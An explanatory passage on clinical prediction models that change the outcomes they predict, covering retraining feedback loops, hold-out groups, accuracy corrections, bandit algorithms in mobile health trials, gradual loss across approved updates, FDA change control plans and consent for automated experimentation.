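where ℓ is the prediction error on one record *z*. Ordinary machine learning treats the distribution as fixed. Here a change in θ alters the patients' outcomes as well as the predictions. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the records it helped to produce gives the same model again. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower PR, after allowing for the effect each model has on its own data.

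Neither property means that patients do well. The ECMO model that predicts 0% survival is stable because every patient it excludes dies, so retraining changes nothing. Its prediction error for those patients is also zero, so no other model can have a lower error for them.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) analyses *naive model replacement*, in which engineers repeatedly replace a risk score with one trained on the latest records. The first score estimates the risk for a patient with given characteristics. The second estimates the risk for the same patient when doctors are acting on the first score. Once the second score replaces the first, doctors stop acting on the first, so the second score's estimate no longer applies.

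In one example, a drug raises the risk of an emergency hospital admission. Doctors learn this from the first score and take patients off the drug. Engineers then train a new score on the patients' original prescriptions and their later admissions. Many patients listed as taking the drug had stopped, so the drug looks safer than it is.

Liley and colleagues write each new score as a function of the last, ρ(new) = *h*(ρ(old)). They assume that a higher score always prompts more treatment and that more treatment lowers the risk, so *h* slopes downwards and crosses the line ρ(new) = ρ(old) exactly once. If the slope at the crossing is −1 or steeper, the scores eventually alternate between two values, unless the first score lies exactly on the crossing. If treatment responds only weakly to the score, and risk only weakly to treatment, the scores converge.

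With a 30% treatment threshold, the sepsis alert's score alternates between 40% and 20%. Suppose instead that doctors treat every patient at a score of 40% and proportionally fewer at lower scores, such as half at 20%. The next score is then *h*(ρ) = 0.4 − 0.5ρ, where ρ is the current score, so successive scores are 40%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and they settle at 26.7%. Because the slope of *h* is −0.5, each score is half as far from 26.7% as the one before it, and on the opposite side.

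At 26.7% the predictions match the outcomes exactly, so an accuracy check would not reveal a problem. But doctors now treat only two-thirds of the patients, and 267 in 1,000 develop shock, compared with 200 if doctors treated everyone. Liley and colleagues also conclude, more generally, that even when naive replacement converges, the result is usually not the best one for patients.

These results do not depend on small samples or poor statistics, because the analysis assumes that each score perfectly estimates the risk in its own period. It also assumes that each period brings new patients and that the effects of earlier treatment have worn off. A hospital that combined records from several periods could detect the alternation and stop it. It would then have to work out whether the older predictions were wrong because patients had changed or because doctors had acted on those predictions,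 which usually requires measuring each patient more often.

### Evidence from simulations and from hospitals

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated retraining models that predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days after admission to intensive care. They used about 130,000 admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, according to OR Manager's *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* (2023).

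The researchers tested three situations. In the first, they simulated the use of a mortality model, then retrained it once. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that the retrained model lost between 9% and 39% of its *specificity*, the share of patients without the outcome whom a model correctly leaves unflagged. For example, if specificity fell by a fifth, from 80% to 64%, false alarms among 1,000 survivors would rise from 200 to 360.

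In the second situation, a kidney injury model was already in use when the researchers built a new mortality model, which lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. In any hospital that runs several algorithms, one product can therefore distort another's training data, even if their makers don't know of each other. In the third situation, both models were in use at once. No way of updating the models worked in every case, according to HealthDay (2023). In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommended that health systems track which patients' care the predictions affected. This tracking costs less than the other remedies, and most of them depend on it.

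This study used data from real patients but simulated how alerts would change their outcomes. The loss of specificity therefore shows what can happen if doctors and treatments behave as the simulation assumed, not how much accuracy a particular hospital has lost.

Hospital data support the first part of the chain, from prediction to treatment. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) describes research on TREWS, a sepsis alert in clinical use. Doctors were more likely to order antibiotics after an alert, and ordered them sooner. The research also linked the system to fewer deaths and less organ failure. If the alert does prevent organ failure, some of the outcomes in its records must have been changed by the intervention.

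It is harder to show that such outcomes caused a particular model's accuracy to decline. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) examines two models in use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, one of which predicted readmission within 30 days. For two and a half years the ratio of observed to expected readmissions showed no clear trend, and then it may have started to fall. Davis and colleagues point out that this could mean better care or a less accurate model. The hospital used the model's score to compare the quality of care, so any improvement might not have come from the score.

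The second model predicted suicidal thoughts or attempts. In February 2021, the median number of patients staff would have to screen to find one true case jumped from 19 to 136 because the hospital had begun to apply the model to a much broader group of patients. Among the original group, the number was still 22. Evaluators should rule out explanations like this before attributing a sudden loss of apparent accuracy to successful treatment.

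The same caution applies to the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that at one large academic centre the model had an AUC of 0.63 and missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that poor results like these may partly reflect alerts that helped patients. But if the model really flagged 60% of the patients on course for sepsis, treatment would have had to prevent sepsis in two-thirds of those flagged for the measured figure to fall to one-third. That would be an extraordinary effect, so successful alerts are unlikely to account for most of the shortfall.

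Studies of software already in use are also scarce in some fields. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* found that only two of the 20 studies it reviewed evaluated tools after deployment.

### Withholding the output from a random group

Liley and colleagues describe the most direct remedy, a *hold-out set*. The hospital chooses some patients at random and does not use the score in their care. Their outcomes show the risk when the score does not influence care, and engineers can retrain the model on those outcomes.

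In the sepsis example, suppose the hospital hides the alert for 100 of the 1,000 flagged patients. If none of them gets early treatment, 40 develop shock, which is 20 more than if the alert had been shown. A model retrained on this group still estimates a risk of 40% and still flags such patients. Hiding the alert for only 50 patients would reduce the number of extra cases to 10, but the 95% confidence interval for the risk would widen from about 30–50% to about 26–54%. The wider interval includes the 30% threshold, so the engineers could no longer be confident that these patients should get an alert.

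Doctors would treat some hold-out patients even without the alert, so withholding it does less harm. The hold-out group then shows the risk under ordinary care without the alert, which is the right comparison for judging whether the alert helps. But doctors may learn from the alerts they do see and apply the lesson to hold-out patients, which would make the comparison less reliable. Randomising whole wards or hospitals reduces this problem but usually takes many more patients.

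Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer to randomise which groups of care-givers have access to the model, then compare patient outcomes. Balcarcel and colleagues, who include van Amsterdam, accept randomised trials as the best standard but note that they can be costly and take years. By the time a trial's results are available, patients and clinical practice may have changed so much that the model needs retraining and another trial. A small permanent hold-out group avoids that delay, but it leaves some patients without the alert for as long as the hospital uses the software.

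### Adjusting for the treatment that patients received

Another option is to keep the alert on for everyone and add the treatment to the model as an input. Ansari and colleagues warn that this can make the problem worse. Sicker patients are more likely to be treated (confounding by indication), so the model may learn that treatment raises the risk. Its predicted risks for treated patients would then be even further above their observed outcomes.

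Feng and colleagues instead monitor only patients who received standard care, without the extra treatment that the alert encourages, so nobody has altered these patients' outcomes by acting on the alert. These patients are unrepresentative because doctors give the extra treatment to most high-risk patients, so their overall event rate or AUC would be misleading. Feng and colleagues therefore compare predicted and observed risk separately at each level of predicted risk.

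Suppose 1,000 patients have a predicted risk of 40% and doctors treat 800 of them. If the choice of whom to treat was unrelated to the patients' underlying risk, and the model is still calibrated, 80 of the 200 untreated patients should have the event. The first of these conditions is called *conditional exchangeability*. It means that among patients with the same prediction and the same values of any other recorded factors in the analysis, untreated patients are no healthier or sicker than treated ones.

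Doctors often do know something extra. They might treat the sicker patients, leaving an untreated group in which only 30% have the event, when 40% of the whole group would have it without treatment. Feng and colleagues show that monitoring can still detect a *change* if this selection bias stays constant. With a constant gap of ten points, both rates rise by the same amount, so if the rate among the untreated later reaches 40%, the whole group's risk without treatment has risen to 50%. The method keeps a running total of the differences between expected and observed outcomes and raises an alarm when the total becomes too large.

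The two assumptions may not hold for long. Doctors who come to rely on the alert may stop using their own judgement about whom to treat, which would change the gap. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, doctors trusted the software so much that they treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost no one below it. This over-trust greatly delayed the alarm when the model's errors developed mainly among the highest-risk patients, because hardly any of those patients remained untreated. It made little difference when risks shifted at both ends of the range.

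The distortion is greatest in a closed loop. With an advisory system, doctors ignore some alerts, and the patients they leave untreated provide a comparison. If software treats every flagged patient, there are no untreated patients above the threshold in whom to measure the risk without treatment. Removing the approval step can therefore remove the data needed to check whether the policy still works. The manufacturer would have to plan for this before automating the action, for example by randomising some decisions or estimating the treatment's effect in a trial.

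### Modelling the untreated outcome

If engineers have a good estimate of the treatment's effect, they can work backwards from the observed outcomes to what would have happened without the alert. Ansari and colleagues use this to correct measures of a model's accuracy. They first estimate the model's effect on the overall event rate:

model's effect = (effect of treatment × share treated after deployment) − (effect of treatment × share treated before).

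Each effect is an average among the patients treated in that period. They then remove the model's effect from the observed results. For example, the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged patients who would have had the event without the model, is

corrected value = observed value − (model's effect / share of patients flagged).

Suppose the hospital in the sepsis example has 10,000 patients. The model flags 1,000 of them, and 200 of those develop shock after treatment, as do 180 of the 9,000 patients without an alert. Nobody received early treatment before deployment. Now a tenth of all patients do, and the treatment lowers their risk by 20 percentage points, so the model's effect is −0.2 × 0.1 = −0.02. The observed positive predictive value is 20%, and the corrected one is 0.2 + 0.02/0.1 = 40%, which is the true figure. The apparent *sensitivity*, the share of all cases that the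 model flagged, is 200 out of 380, or 53%. After correction it is 400 out of 580, or 69%.

Ansari and colleagues tested the method on a million simulated patients treated by 100 simulated doctors. When the model raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected estimate of sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value, and that of positive predictive value by about 65%. The corrected estimates stayed close to the true values, even when a new laboratory test or another algorithm also led doctors to treat more patients.

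The simulation was an easier test of the method than a hospital would be. The simulated doctors never chose treatment using knowledge of a patient that was missing from the data, so the test left out hidden confounding, the biggest threat to the estimate of the treatment's effect. If engineers in the sepsis example believed that treatment lowered the risk by 10 percentage points instead of 20, the corrected positive predictive value would be 30% instead of 40%. The error is smaller if the alert hardly changes the number of patients treated, as in a full intensive care unit, where an alert may change who gets a bed without adding beds.

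The method is also limited to yes-or-no outcomes, one prediction per patient and software that influences doctors only through its alerts. Many hospital systems update their scores every hour and display them to staff whether or not an alert fires. The paper is a preprint, and its authors leave these cases to later work.

Developers can instead build the treatment's effect into the model from the start. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend *prediction under intervention*, which estimates a patient's risk under each possible treatment. For the sepsis patients, such a model would predict a 40% risk without early treatment and a 20% risk with it, so a fall in observed cases to 200 would match the second prediction. Automated insulin delivery already does something similar by accounting for insulin on board. Sepsis is harder because the effect of each treatment is much less certain. Ideally, developers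 would estimate that effect from randomised trials rather than ordinary records.

### Judging the system by patient outcomes

All these corrections are meant to recover a measure of accuracy, but hospitals use prediction models to help patients. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, explain that a model's accuracy is only loosely connected to how much it helps patients. In records from before the alert existed, a model could have saved at most the patients it would have correctly flagged. If treatment prevents half the events in every group, a model that flags 100 true cases prevents 50 events and one that flags 80 prevents 40, so the more sensitive model is better.

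The ranking of models can fail if only some patients respond to treatment. Suppose two models each flag 100 of 200 true cases, but one finds patients who are too ill to benefit and the other finds patients whom treatment can save. Their sensitivity is identical, but only the second is useful. Old records are an even poorer guide when a model makes a new prediction every hour, because acting on the first alert changes the measurements used to produce every later one.

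Measuring deaths, organ failure or cases of shock directly avoids these problems, but the results can be hard to interpret. If a hospital simply compares outcomes before and after the software arrived, any difference could reflect the season, new treatments or a change in who comes to the hospital. An accurate model may also bring no improvement, because doctors ignore it or have no effective treatment to offer, as Ansari and colleagues note. Poor results would then show that the whole arrangement was failing, but not which part to fix.

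A randomised comparison deals with most of the first problem. If randomisation isn't possible, *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* recommends *target trial emulation*, in which researchers write a protocol for the trial they would have liked to run, then follow it as closely as existing records allow. The protocol has to specify both the model and the action that follows an alert. This makes the comparison clearer, but it can't supply information missing from the records.

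### Is it ethical to withhold an established tool?

Ansari and colleagues object to randomly withholding a tool's output once clinicians have adopted the tool as the standard of care. Patients without the output may then be at risk, or may unfairly get less of the staff's attention. They might even be worse off than patients were before the software existed, because nurses and doctors may have stopped doing checks that the software now does. A hospital that believes its alert prevents deaths would also have to tell some families that it had switched the alert off to collect data.

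One argument for withholding alerts from a hold-out group is that the tool may have been adopted without proof that it helps. Balcarcel and colleagues observe that many of those involved want to put models into hospital record systems quickly, as if doing so carried no risk. If nobody has shown that an alert improves outcomes, patients in the hold-out group are not losing a proven benefit and may be avoiding unnecessary treatment. Even a tool that once helped may stop helping as patients and practice change.

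Withholding treatment from some patients can also protect later ones. In the sepsis example, a hold-out group of 100 leads to 20 extra cases of shock, while retraining the model badly enough to end treatment for all 1,000 flagged patients would cause 200. On average, the hold-out group would therefore prevent more cases of shock than it caused if it reduced the chance of that mistake by more than ten percentage points. But the patients who go untreated are not the ones who benefit, and the calculation holds only if no safer method would have caught the mistake.

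A hospital with a good trial estimate of the treatment's effect may have an alternative to withholding treatment at random. It can correct the accuracy figures as Ansari and colleagues propose, or leave the model unchanged until it has better evidence. Random withholding is therefore hard to defend for a tool with a large proven benefit, particularly if an untreated patient could die within hours. For a tool that spread without a trial, random withholding is easier to defend than using the tool on everyone indefinitely without finding out whether it works.

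A less drastic design is to withhold alerts only from patients near the threshold, who usually have less to gain from treatment than those at the highest risk. Outcomes near the threshold are also the most useful for deciding where to set it. When engineers want to replace a model, the hospital could instead randomise which version triggers the alert, as Schuler and colleagues suggest for comparing models. This would show whether patients do better with the old version or the new one, and every patient would still be covered by one of them, but it would not show the risk without any alert.

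## Algorithms that keep learning in use

In the sepsis example, engineers decided when to retrain the model and when to install the result. Other software is *adaptive*, meaning that it changes its own policy while patients are using it. A *locked* algorithm gives the same output for the same input until someone releases a new version. Manufacturers and researchers use the word "adaptive" for at least four arrangements, some much riskier than others.

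### Four arrangements called adaptive

| Arrangement | Example | Risk it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning to one patient within fixed limits | An insulin pump updates its estimate of the user's insulin needs | A fault or an unusual week leads to wrong doses for that user |
| Periodic retraining with a new release | Engineers halve *k* in the noradrenaline rule for patients over 75 | The policy goes out of date between releases, and a bad release reaches every patient |
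| Continuous automatic updating | A risk model recalculates its coefficients whenever new outcomes arrive | Nobody examines a version before it affects patients |
| Active experimentation | A messaging programme tries a less promising message to find out whether it works | Some patients get an action that looks worse on current data |

Tuning to one patient is the easiest arrangement to test, because the tuning rule and its limits stay fixed. Suppose a pump may set its estimate of the user's insulin sensitivity between 40 and 60 mg/dL per unit. The true value is 50, but after a bad week the pump sets it to 40. At a reading of 180, with a target of 110, the pump gives 1.75 units instead of 1.4, and glucose falls to about 93. The manufacturer can test both ends of the range before release.

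A periodically retrained model can become outdated if the gaps between updates are long. In *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) contrast QRISK, a cardiovascular risk score updated yearly, with EuroSCORE, a heart surgery score whose second version came 13 years after the first. Patients' outcomes after heart surgery improved rapidly, so the original EuroSCORE soon became outdated. Even a new release can be out of date. If the death rate fell steadily from 10% to 5% over the five years covered by the training data, the model would predict a rate of about 7.5% on its first day in use, when the current rate was 5%.

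Continuous updating shortens this lag but makes testing harder. If a model changes with every new patient, only the next patient is available to test each version. Jenkins and colleagues therefore argue that developers should validate the updating system as a whole. They also warn that a patient whose condition has not changed may get a different risk estimate a month later because the model has changed.

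The updating system also needs a rule for how much old data to keep. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, explain that a model retrained only on recent records can lose what it learned earlier (*catastrophic forgetting*). Retraining on all past records may make the model adapt too slowly. Because medical data accumulate slowly, a simple correction to the predicted risks often works well, while refitting the whole model is more likely to fit noise.

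These methods learn from whatever treatment patients happen to receive. In active experimentation, the software also chooses some treatments in order to learn from them.

### How a bandit learns

A *bandit algorithm* chooses among several actions, observes a reward and shifts its later choices towards the actions that have produced higher rewards. The name comes from the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler facing several machines has to spend money on each to find out which pays best.

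Suppose a programme sends a patient with diabetes one text message each morning, either a plain reminder or feedback on how many doses the patient took last week. The reward is 1 if the patient takes the tablets that day and 0 if not. So far the patient has taken them on 6 of 10 days with a reminder and 2 of 4 days with feedback.

A common method, *Thompson sampling*, keeps a range of plausible success rates for each message. If every rate was equally plausible at the start, the average estimate is (successes + 1) / (days + 2), which gives 58% for the reminder and 50% for feedback. Each morning the software draws one plausible rate at random for each message and sends the message with the higher draw. It sends feedback 37% of the time, even though feedback has the lower average, because four days are too few to rule out a high success rate.

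This morning the algorithm selects feedback, and the patient takes the tablets. The patient has now taken them 3 of the 5 times the algorithm selected feedback, so the estimated success rate for feedback rises to 57% and its chance of selection tomorrow rises to 48%. If the patient had missed the tablets, the estimate would have fallen to 43% and the chance of selection to 25%.

An algorithm that always sent the message with the higher estimated success rate could keep sending the worse one. Suppose the true success rates are 58% for the reminder and 70% for feedback. The software would keep sending the reminder, whose estimate would stay near 58%, and the estimate for feedback would stay at 50% because no new data could correct it. Over 180 days, the patient would miss about 22 more doses than with daily feedback. Exploring can also lead to missed doses. If feedback works only 40% of the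 time, each feedback message sent in place of a reminder leads to 0.18 more missed doses on average. Once enough evidence against feedback builds up, the software rarely sends it.

A *contextual bandit* also takes the patient's circumstances into account. Oralytics, a programme that prompts people to brush their teeth, is a good example. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, give its estimate of how much a prompt would help as a linear model:

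advantage of prompting = β₀ + β₁ × time of day + β₂ × recent brushing + β₃ × recent prompts + β₄ × app use yesterday.

The algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for each β and narrows that range as data arrive. It can therefore learn to send prompts in the evening to people who brush poorly and to send none in the morning to people who brush well.

### When the reward misleads

A bandit improves whatever its developers reward, which may differ from what patients need. Suppose a suggestion to take a walk adds 150 steps in the next half hour. It also makes the user a little more tired of suggestions, which reduces their step count by 20 at each of the next ten decision times. Overall, the user takes 50 fewer steps. If the reward covers only the next half hour, the algorithm records a gain of 150 and sends more suggestions.

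This is a realistic danger. HeartSteps is a phone app that suggests physical activity. In *Personalized HeartSteps*, Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) report strong evidence from the app's first study that its suggestions had less effect the longer people had taken part. Rewarding the algorithm for a whole month's steps would capture the delayed harm, but the total would also reflect weather, illness and holidays, so the algorithm would need far more data to learn anything.

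The developers of HeartSteps instead added a running measure of recent suggestions, which they call dosage:

new dosage = 0.95 × old dosage + 1 if the app has sent a suggestion since the last decision time.

The dosage would climb towards 20 if the algorithm sent a suggestion at all five daily decision times, and would average about 6 if it sent them at 30% of those times. Once suggestions stop, the dosage halves in just under three days. The algorithm estimates how many steps another suggestion would lose later, given the current dosage, and compares this with the steps it would gain now. A suggestion that adds 100 steps now might be worthwhile at a dosage of 6, where it would lose 60 steps later, but not at 15, where it would lose 140.

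Oralytics makes a similar correction in the reward, by subtracting a penalty for some prompts from the measured quality of brushing. The penalty applies when a person has recently had many prompts, and it starts at a lower number of prompts for people who already brush well. If a prompt raised brushing from 100 seconds to 110 but the penalty was 20, the reward would be 90, and the algorithm would learn to send fewer prompts. The developers chose the size of the penalty, and if they set it too high, people who need prompts will not get them.

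A reward can also measure the wrong thing. MiWaves, an app meant to reduce cannabis use among people aged 18 to 25, rewarded its algorithm for engagement with the app and its messages, according to *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026). Engagement is quick to measure and may well be necessary for the messages to work. But the algorithm could earn high rewards by finding the moments when people like to use the app, even if they used just as much cannabis.

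### HeartSteps and Oralytics

The first HeartSteps study was a *micro-randomised trial*, which randomises each person again at every moment when the software might act. It followed 37 inactive adults for 42 days. Five times a day, the app had a fixed 0.30 probability of sending a suggestion, which gives up to 7,770 randomised decisions. The algorithm did not learn during the study, but its developers used the data to choose the features for a learning version, set its starting estimates and build a simulator to test it.

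The learning version was for people with stage 1 hypertension (mildly raised blood pressure), and it updated its estimates every night. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, the trial's protocol, describes a year-long study with a single group. Such a trial can measure how a suggestion affects steps in the next half hour, but it can't show whether people walked more than they would have with a fixed schedule, because no comparison group had one.

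A learning algorithm may also seem to have found a pattern that arose by chance. *Did we personalize?* (2023) presents a check for this and applies it to 91 HeartSteps users. Researchers build a simulation from the trial's data, remove any real difference between acting and not acting, and run the algorithm in it many times. If the simulated runs often show the same pattern as the real trial, the pattern is weak evidence of learning.

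Trella and colleagues ran the same check on Oralytics. The trial enrolled 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles between September 2023 and July 2024 and gave each of them a toothbrush with sensors. For 70 days the algorithm decided twice a day whether to send each person a prompt, and every Sunday it updated a single model with everyone's data. The researchers examined 16 combinations of circumstances and highlighted three. The algorithm had learned that prompts helped in the evening when a person had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app the day before. It had also learned that prompts did not help in the morning when a person had brushed well, received more prompts and opened the app. The third combination was a morning when a person had brushed poorly, received more prompts and not opened the app. The estimated benefit in that case rose during the trial, but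 it rose about as much in simulations with no true benefit.

The developers pooled everyone's data because 140 decisions per person are few to learn from. They concluded that pooling was worthwhile, but the advantage in their simulations was tiny. The average brushing score was 69.7 seconds with a shared model and 69.4 with a separate model for each person. The paper leaves the trial's main health analysis to later work. This trial also had a single group, and the developers planned a randomised second phase for spring 2025.

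The HeartSteps team has since returned to fixed randomisation for a new group of patients. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes ADAPT, a micro-randomised trial in cardiac rehabilitation that lasts about three months per person. Twice a day, the app either sends or withholds an activity suggestion, with equal probability. The researchers use the data to build a simulator and to set the starting estimates for a learning algorithm in a forthcoming trial. This order is sensible because the algorithm does not have to start from nothing with its first patients.

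### Trials with a comparison group

*The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reports REINFORCE, a randomised trial in 60 people with type 2 diabetes and above-target blood glucose. For six months, 29 of them received a daily text message that a contextual bandit put together from five features, such as positive or negative framing and feedback on recent doses. The other 31 received no such messages. Electronic pill bottles recorded when people in both groups took their tablets.

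People took 74.3% of their doses with the messages and 67.7% without them, a difference of 6.6 percentage points. When the analysis adjusted for differences between the groups at the start, the difference was 13.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 27.1. This result is fragile because the trial was small and the estimated effect doubled after adjustment. Adherence also varied more than twice as much between patients as the researchers had assumed when they chose the sample size.

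The larger problem is that the trial compared learned messages with no messages. An ordinary daily reminder might have worked just as well, and Lauffenburger and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the benefit of personalisation from that of texting. The algorithm did shift from negative towards positive framing during the trial, and its five features explained more of the variation in adherence by the end, but neither finding shows that patients benefited from the learning.

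The DIAMANTE trial tested a bandit algorithm in people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, randomised participants to daily messages chosen by the bandit, daily messages chosen at random, or a control group that received only a weekly question about mood. Over 24 weeks, daily steps rose by 19% with the bandit, 1.6% with random messages and 3.9% in the control group.

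This evidence for learning is weaker than it looks because the three groups started from different levels. The bandit group's estimated daily steps rose from 3,197 to 3,803, while the random group's went from 3,698 to 3,757. The two groups finished only 46 steps apart, and part of the bandit group's rise may be a return to normal after a low start. The bandit group also received more messages, because the algorithm chose "no message" much less often than random selection did. The analysis covered 168 people instead of the planned 276 and left out those with fewer than 28 days of step data. DIAMANTE is still the more informative trial about learning, but its result needs repeating in a larger group.

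### Safeguards in these programmes

HeartSteps and Oralytics both kept the probability of each action away from 0 and 1. In Oralytics, a smooth curve converts the estimated advantage of a prompt into a probability between a lower and an upper limit. If the limits were 0.2 and 0.8, someone whose data strongly indicated that prompts did not help would still receive about 28 over the 140 decision times, and new data could still correct the estimate if it was wrong. The limits also make off-policy evaluation steadier, because no single decision can get a very large weight.

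Probability limits don't make an action safe. If one of the two actions were a dangerous dose, a lower limit of 0.2 would guarantee that some patients received it. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, note that when an action such as giving a drug can have side effects, the patient's current state restricts which actions the algorithm may choose. Clinicians would have to set that restriction before learning began.

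Oralytics also had a fallback policy for technical failures. Every morning the server prepared a schedule for the rest of each person's 70 days, and the phone stored it when the person opened the app. If the phone could not get a new schedule, it followed the old one. If the server could not build a schedule, it chose each action with a probability of 0.5. The system stored incomplete or malformed data, but the algorithm did not learn from them. The trial needed all three measures. The learning service went down twice, in November 2023 and January 2024, and each outage affected more than 20 people over two days.

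Choosing at random whether to send a toothbrushing prompt is an acceptable fallback because neither sending nor withholding one does much harm, but the same fallback would be dangerous in an insulin pump.

Both Oralytics and MiWaves had live checks on whether the algorithm was sending a reasonable number of prompts and keeping its probabilities within the limits. These checks never detected a breach, but failures occurred elsewhere in both systems. On the first day of MiWaves, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the learning software did not receive the updated list, and one person got the action meant for another. The team fixed this within a day. The MiWaves server later ran out of memory. In Oralytics, staff noticed that very few people had prompts scheduled, and found that another part of the system had stopped waiting for the schedules and sent out blank ones.

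An engineering fault that the checks did not catch in time made the data from 7 of the 79 Oralytics participants unusable. Losing a record of toothbrushing matters little to the participant, but the same fault in a drug-dosing system could leave the algorithm learning from incomplete records of what patients had received.

### How acceptable updates add up to a large loss

Regulators and hospitals often accept a new version if it is "not much worse" than the current one, because requiring proof of improvement would block useful changes such as support for a new sensor. Suppose a sepsis alert has a sensitivity of 90%, and an update passes if it lowers sensitivity by no more than 2 percentage points. Ten successive updates that each lower it by 1.5 points would all pass, but sensitivity would fall to 75%, and the alert would miss 250 of every 1,000 patients with sepsis instead of 100.

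Comparing every update with the original version would stop this at the second update, which is 3 points below the original. However, the original may have worsened as patients and practice changed. If it now detects only 80% of cases, a version that detects 79% would pass. A hospital should therefore test both versions on current patients and set a minimum detection rate for every version.

A second problem is that repeated testing gives unacceptable updates more chances to pass by luck. Suppose a test wrongly passes 5% of unacceptable updates. If a manufacturer submits 20 unacceptable updates over several years, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. One solution is to limit the total chance of a wrong approval across the whole series to 5%. The first test might allow a 2.5% chance, the second 1.25%, and so on, halving each time. The tenth test would then allow only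 about 0.005%, which would block most good updates too.

Feng, Emerson and Simon studied this problem in a 2021 paper on approval policies for machine-learning devices. They call the gradual loss "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. They proposed two automatic policies that can restore part of the error budget when an update passes. One limits the expected number of bad approvals, and the other limits their share of all approvals. In their simulations, simple policies without such limits regularly led to bio-creep, while the two proposed policies kept bad approvals under control and still approved most of the useful updates.

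Feng and colleagues point out in their 2022 article that these guarantees assume each new patient is an independent draw from the population in which the software will be used. But manufacturers often update software because that population has changed. A guarantee about average performance also does not protect every subgroup. If an update raises performance by 2 points in 90% of patients and lowers it by 10 points in the rest, average performance still improves by 0.8 points.

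### The predetermined change control plan

For many years the FDA expected makers to keep their algorithms locked after approval and to seek a new review for significant changes. In 2019 it proposed that a maker could submit an "algorithm change protocol" in advance, describing how it would produce and validate modifications. This became the *predetermined change control plan*, which lists the permitted changes to a device and how the maker will test each one. Congress gave the plans a legal basis in 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

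A plan has three parts. The first describes the specific modifications. The second is a protocol that sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests and their pass marks, and how the maker will install the update and inform users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might interact. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the maker can make the listed changes without a new submission, provided it follows the protocol. If an update fails its test, the maker can't release it under the plan.

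For the noradrenaline controller, a plan might let the manufacturer vary *k* between 0.001 and 0.003 for different age groups. The protocol could require a test on simulated patients and on the records of 2,000 recent operations, with a limit on how often blood pressure overshoots the target. The plan would not cover using the controller in children if the FDA had authorised it only for adults, because that would change the device's intended use.

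The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically as well as changes people make by hand, so in principle a device could update itself without staff approving each version. The manufacturer would have to specify in advance what could change and by how much, and the automatic test would have to be good enough to replace an engineer's judgement. This is feasible for a single number with a narrow range, but much harder for a large neural network, where an update can change thousands of outputs in ways that a fixed set of tests may not cover.

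How well a plan works also depends on what each new version is compared with. If the protocol tests each version against the one before it, the plan could authorise the gradual loss described above.

### When experimentation on patients needs consent

A change control plan does not settle whether software may try different treatments on patients to learn. US federal rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. Work that only aims to improve care within one hospital often falls outside this definition. Research on people normally requires ethics committee review and participants' informed consent. The committee can waive consent if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal and the study could not practicably go ahead without the waiver.

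This makes the purpose of an experiment more important than its risk. If a clinic randomises the wording of its appointment reminders to reduce missed visits, the experiment may count as quality improvement. The same experiment may count as research if the clinic plans from the start to publish the results as a general finding. REINFORCE, DIAMANTE, Oralytics and MiWaves all had ethics committee approval and consent procedures, although their messages were unlikely to hurt anyone. A company that ran one of these algorithms as a product feature might face less scrutiny, even though it would be experimenting on its users in the same way.

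Supporters of learning health systems reply that ordinary care already experiments on patients without learning from the results. Doctors start vasopressin at very different stages of septic shock, and a patient's treatment may depend on who is on duty. Suppose half of a hospital's doctors prefer one drug and half another, each group treats 1,000 patients a year, and one drug's death rate is 2 percentage points lower. Twenty patients a year then die because nobody knows which drug is better. Randomising the choice would expose patients to the same two drugs and could show which one is better. A bandit algorithm would also give later patients the better drug more often as evidence accumulated.

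The argument is strong when doctors choose out of habit, but much weaker when they choose for reasons specific to the patient, because randomisation then removes a judgement that may have been protecting the patient. Patients may also want to know that software is choosing their treatment partly to learn from them, even if the added risk is close to zero. A reasonable compromise is to limit experimentation without individual consent to low-risk options already in common use, tell patients about it, and let doctors and patients opt out. Software should need each patient's consent before trying a dose that no doctor would otherwise choose.

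Strong evidence that one treatment is better can also make it wrong to keep experimenting. Suppose a programme must assign each drug with a probability of at least 0.2, and its data now show a 99% chance that drug A saves more lives than drug B. The programme would still give drug B to one patient in five. Continuing to experiment like this hardly matters for a toothbrushing prompt, but a hospital could not defend it for sepsis, so the protocol must state in advance how much evidence will end the experiment.

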